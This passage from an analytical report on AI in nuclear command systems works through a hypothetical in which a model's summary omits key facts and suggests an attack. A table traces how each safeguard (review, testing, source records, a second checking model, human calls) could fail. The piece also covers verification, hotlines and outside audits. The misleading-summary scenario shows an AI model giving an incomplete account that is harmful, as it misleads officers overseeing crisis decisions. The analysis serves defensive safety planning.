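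The model combines the reports into a summary for the duty officer, who reads that the rival is dispersing its missiles and has penetrated the radar network, "consistent with preparations for an attack". The summary contains no invented facts, but it is badly misleading because it leaves out the yearly exercise and the age of the intrusion.

| Step | Safeguard that could act | What could still get through |
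|---|---|---|
| The command post starts using the model to judge intentions | A firebreak requires a new review before the model takes on this job | Staff may regard a phrase such as "consistent with" as part of a summary |
| Testers assess the model | The assessment checks for omitted facts and watches tired operators | Nobody may test this combination of reports |
| The model merges the reports | A record of origin links each statement to its source | A busy officer may not open the links |
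| A second system checks the summary | A separate model, or a person, works from the original reports | Two models trained on similar text may make the same connection |
| The commander considers a higher alert | The commander telephones the satellite and cyber teams; launch systems remain disconnected | The commander may raise the alert before the teams reply |
| The rival notices the higher alert | A hotline lets the two governments explain themselves | The rival may not answer, or may not believe the explanation |
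| Officials investigate afterwards | A fail-safe review looks for the same fault elsewhere | The review comes too late for this crisis |

A heavy workload makes the later checks less reliable. The model might drop a crucial fact from one report in 1,000, and the post might receive 200 reports on an ordinary day. If officers catch 90% of these omissions, one gets past them about every 50 days. In a crisis, the post might receive 1,000 reports a day and its tired officers might catch only half of the omissions. One would then get past them about every two days, even though the model's error rate had not changed.

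The simplest remedy would be to narrow what the model does. It could summarize each report separately, keep any sentence about timing or doubt, and leave people to connect the events. The officer would then read two short summaries that mentioned the exercise and the old intrusion. This would lose some of the speed that made the model attractive. People can also connect unrelated events, but they would at least have the facts that count against the connection.

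AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never hand a nuclear decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice. That is plausible when a leader knows the advice comes from AI. But in this case, the president might hear only that the command post believed an attack was being prepared.

### Using AI to lower nuclear risk

AI could also make nuclear arms limits easier to verify. Kimball proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze the number of strategic launchers they have. By his count, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has about 550 including empty silos, and Britain and France have 96 between them. Image-analysis software could search whole countries for new silos and pass doubtful sites to analysts. It could not detect whether a silo held a missile,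 and mobile launchers would be harder to count. A state might also hide its launchers, because the same images could help a rival target them.

Similar methods can help find secret nuclear programmes by combining satellite images, trade records and other data. AI companies can also look for warning signs among their own users. Anthropic and the US nuclear weapons agency built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to flag potentially harmful conversations about nuclear technology. It works only on systems where a company has installed it, so it would miss someone running a downloaded model on a private computer.

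Long considers rerouting messages around a damaged network one of the less risky uses of AI in crisis communications. Through its CATALINK project, the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflicts or stopping them from escalating. Neither would help if a government refused to answer. Language models might also translate urgent messages, but a small error of tone could make an offer read like a threat, so a human translator should check the translations.

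Fake messages are a related danger. Su and colleagues describe how AI-generated videos and disinformation spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. They recommend training diplomats and officers to recognise such material, and suggest that a hotline for AI-related operations could be particularly useful to these two countries. Training will help less as fakes improve. An authenticated line between governments protects better because officials can ask the other side directly.

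Maintenance offers smaller but more certain gains. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists safer weapons handling, planning and predictive maintenance among the possible benefits. Long thinks AI might help prevent mistakes like those the US Air Force made in handling nuclear weapons and components in 2007. A missed fault in a spare part is easier to correct than a false warning of attack.

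### Would restraint cost an advantage?

Opponents of unilateral limits argue that a country that slows its adoption of AI will fall behind a rival that doesn't. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Some limits would also mean giving up military advantages. Software that reassigned targets when a missile failed could make a nuclear force more efficient, and Long suggests it might let a state keep fewer weapons, although he considers this use risky.

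The objection that a state loses by restraining itself alone is much weaker for safeguards against its own errors. A command gains nothing by believing a false summary sooner than its rival would. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent made a similar point about the understanding reached in Shenzhen, saying that competition had "nothing to do with" requiring a human in major military operations. Testing, records of origin and separate warning channels cost money and cause some delay, but a state can benefit from them whatever its rival does. The objection is stronger for bans on using AI to track submarines or plan nuclear strikes, because a state that gave up these uses alone would lose a capability its rival kept.

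### Can outsiders review a secret system?

Nuclear command systems need secrecy because a published list of their weaknesses would help an attacker. Critics can therefore argue that outside reviewers will see too little to be useful or reveal too much. The American fail-safe review partly answers this objection, because an independent committee examined the systems and briefed Congress. Reviewers need security clearances and enough technical knowledge to question what operators tell them, but they do not have to publish the flaws they find.

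Governments could be more open about their procedures than about their equipment. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls for independent audits and for regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations. A government could report how often it tests a model and who can suspend its use without revealing how the model detects a missile. A rival could not confirm such reports, so they would not fully reassure it. In reports for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, Russia and the United States both affirmed a human role in nuclear decisions, but neither offered the other a way to check.

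Force deployments are harder to keep secret. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation, and rivals could observe some of the changes, such as fewer mobile launchers on patrol. A president who did not have to respond before the missiles landed could wait for the radar data and ask the satellite team what the summary had left out.
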